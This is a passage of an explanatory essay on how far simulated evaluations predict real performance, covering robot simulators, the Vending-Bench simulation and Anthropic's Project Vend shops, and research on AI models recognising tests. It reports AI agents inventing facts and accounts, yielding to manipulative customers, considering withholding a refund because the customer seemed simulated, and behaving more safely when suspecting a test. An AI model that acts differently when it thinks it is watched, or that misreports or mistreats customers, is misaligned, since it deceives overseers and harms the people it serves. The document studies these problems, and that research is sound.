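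A high correlation may also not last once developers start using the simulator. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences from reality can make it hard to raise a simulated score in a way that also improves the real robot. Most published correlations come from policies that nobody had tuned to the simulator. If the parcel company trains twenty new versions of its robot and keeps the one with the highest simulated score, it may pick the one that best exploits the open doors. The company should therefore repeat the real trials with the new versions.

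### When the scores agree but the failures differ

Simulated scores can be too low or too high. Veo's success rates were lower than the real ones, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its learned simulator than on real robots. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for a small robot arm, found that every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points.

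*SO-101 Bench* paired each simulated trial with a real one, so it could compare individual attempts as well as averages. The two results agreed in 56 to 91 per cent of pairs, depending on the policy. When they disagreed, the robot succeeded only in simulation 57 times and only in reality 10 times. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot could easily knock it out of place. The engineers could fix this by correcting the simulated bin's weight, but they could not have identified the problem from the average gap alone. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper limit on real ones. That fits its own results, but Veo's errors show that it isn't a general rule.

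A system can have the same success rate in simulation and in reality but fail for different reasons. Suppose the parcel robot completes 80 per cent of its trips in both places, but gets stuck at the lift in the simulation and at shut doors in the building. Improving how it handles the lift would raise its simulated score but not its real one. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore compares how often policies fail at each stage of a task. In one of its examples, a learned simulator still predicted high success after a basket had moved, though success in the reference environment fell sharply. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that some learned simulators show a robot completing a grasp that should have failed, which raises the scores of weak policies most. Its own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 points, but the paper measured error against a conventional simulator, so this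 doesn't establish agreement with reality.

### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

The same comparison is harder for a business, because nobody can run the same month twice. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has tried both a simulated business and real ones. Its simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gave language models $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day. Each model had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings, over up to 2,000 messages. A model's score was the value of its cash and stock at the end.

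GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the simulated suppliers' email replies using facts about real wholesalers. A formula simulated the customers, who could buy products but could not ask for anything. For each product, GPT-4o set a usual price, a normal sales level and an *elasticity*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −1.5, a price 10 per cent above the usual one cuts sales by about 15 per cent. The program then adjusted sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and added some random variation.

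Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who played once, for five hours. Its results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing because it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It declared the business closed, then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) then put a model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a real shop for about a month. The shop was a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and it lost money. Claudius could find suppliers for unusual requests, but customers talked it into discount codes and free goods. After one customer jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, others asked for them too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost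 $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. When someone pointed out that almost all its customers were entitled to its staff discount, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs attributes the gap mainly to real customers being able to talk to the agent. That is plausible, since the simulation's formula couldn't generate requests for discounts, so a model that couldn't refuse them lost nothing there. But the two tests differed in many other ways.

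| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Several, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic staff, who sent messages and often tried to trick the agent |
| Wholesalers | GPT-4o, using facts about real firms | Andon Labs, without telling the agent |
| Stock | Items that fit a vending machine | Almost anything a customer requested |
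| Length | Up to 2,000 messages | About a month |
| Repeats | Five runs per model | One |

Project Vend is good evidence that persuasive customers can ruin a business run by this kind of agent, but it doesn't measure how far Vending-Bench overstates profits. Sonnet 3.7, the model behind the shop's agent, Claudius, was not among the models in the original Vending-Bench results, so its real and simulated results can't be compared. The real customers also weren't typical, and a fridge of free drinks stood next to the shop. One kind of failure did appear in both the simulation and the real shop. Vending-Bench had shown models losing track of the facts during long runs, and Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent employee and told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

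### Later shops and a harder simulation

A second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) described a longer trial with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The shop had expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of its customers and browse the web, and a second AI agent managed it. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

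So much changed at once that the improvement cannot be attributed to any single change. Anthropic thought that making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request was among the most useful changes. The manager cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Customers on the staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have helped even an unchanged agent.

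Employees had also found new tricks. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that his colleagues had voted on a name for the manager, and Claudius eventually announced that a human employee was now chief executive. Someone building a simulation like Vending-Bench could add customers who haggle, but would be unlikely to think of situations like these.

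Andon Labs applied what it learned to the second version of its simulation. This version lasts a simulated year and adds problems such as dishonest suppliers and delays, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Models have since earned far more in simulation. In a version where several models compete, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

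The real businesses have done worse. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Petersson (2026) described a shop in San Francisco that a series of Claude models had run from March to June. It took $17,194 and spent $15,744 on running the models, which left $1,450 towards rent, stock and wages. In Stockholm, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café that lost about $6,000 before fixed costs. It ordered too much, and when a customer claimed to have a 99 per cent discount, it explained how to get the staff to apply it. GPT-5.5 then took over and did somewhat better, but the two models faced different conditions because Gemini had been in charge during the publicity of the opening. A shop with rent and employees also differs from a vending machine business, so these losses don't show that the newer simulation ranks models wrongly.

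Petersson addresses this lack of repeats by copying a real episode into a simulation. Andon Labs also runs radio stations with AI presenters, and one of them, a Gemini model, played a listener's request that turned out to be a marching song of the Nazi-era German army. The company replayed the request 25 times to each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. The parcel company could do the same with any trip that went wrong, as long as its simulation includes whatever caused the problem.

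### Systems that recognise a simulation

Simulated and real results can also differ because the system notices whether it is in a simulation. In a Vending-Bench run that Petersson described, Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a customer's refund because the customer was only part of a simulation. Testers can't tell from the simulation alone whether the model would have treated a real customer honestly or found another excuse.

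According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), clues that a scenario is a test come from both the environment and the task. A builder can remove clues in the environment, such as an office network with no ordinary traffic, by adding what is missing. But if the task involves a very high-stakes decision, a model may reasonably doubt that anyone would leave it to an AI system, however realistic the surroundings.

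One way to measure recognition is to ask a model to sort records of tests from records of real use, which shows whether it can tell the difference when asked. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which leading models did this better than chance, but even the best did worse than a simple human baseline. Researchers can also search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, which shows whether it raises the matter unprompted. This method can be unreliable. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used GPT-5 to look for suspicion in transcripts, but when researchers read the flagged passages, all the flags for models other than Claude were mistaken or ambiguous.

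A third method is to train a *probe*, a simple program that reads a network's internal activity, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the probe scored above 0.7 for all six models, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' internal activity therefore contains information that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, but this information might concern the prompts' style, and it does not necessarily affect a model's behavior.

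Models that suspect a test sometimes behave differently. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models on hazardous tasks, both in single exchanges and while they controlled a simulated robot. Where their reasoning was visible, the models expressed suspicion of a test in 19 per cent of the single exchanges and 6 per cent of the robot trials. They rarely remarked that the surroundings were simulated, even though the camera pictures didn't look real. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the trials in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others, and two other models showed the same pattern.

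If suspicion caused that caution, the simulation would make the model look safer than it is. The error would be small if suspicion were uncommon. A model that suspected a test in a fifth of its trials would act unsafely in 36 per cent of all trials, compared with 39 per cent if it never suspected one. But an obvious hazard might instead make a model both more careful and more suspicious. In one trial, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that the right answer might be to refuse, then decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

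Experiments that change a model's reasoning give better evidence of what causes its behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes work on models that secretly break rules, in which removing their thoughts about being tested could make them do so more often. In contrast, Fable's thoughts about the refund suggested that it behaved worse in a simulation. A tester therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that every system behaves better when it suspects a test.

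More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real use, in simulations of that use and in traditional tests. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in traditional tests.

A real trial can also look like a test to the parcel robot. If engineers follow it down the corridor, it may behave as carefully as it does in the simulation, and the two sets of results will agree even if the robot is less careful when nobody is watching. The company should therefore draw some of its real sample from the records of ordinary working days.
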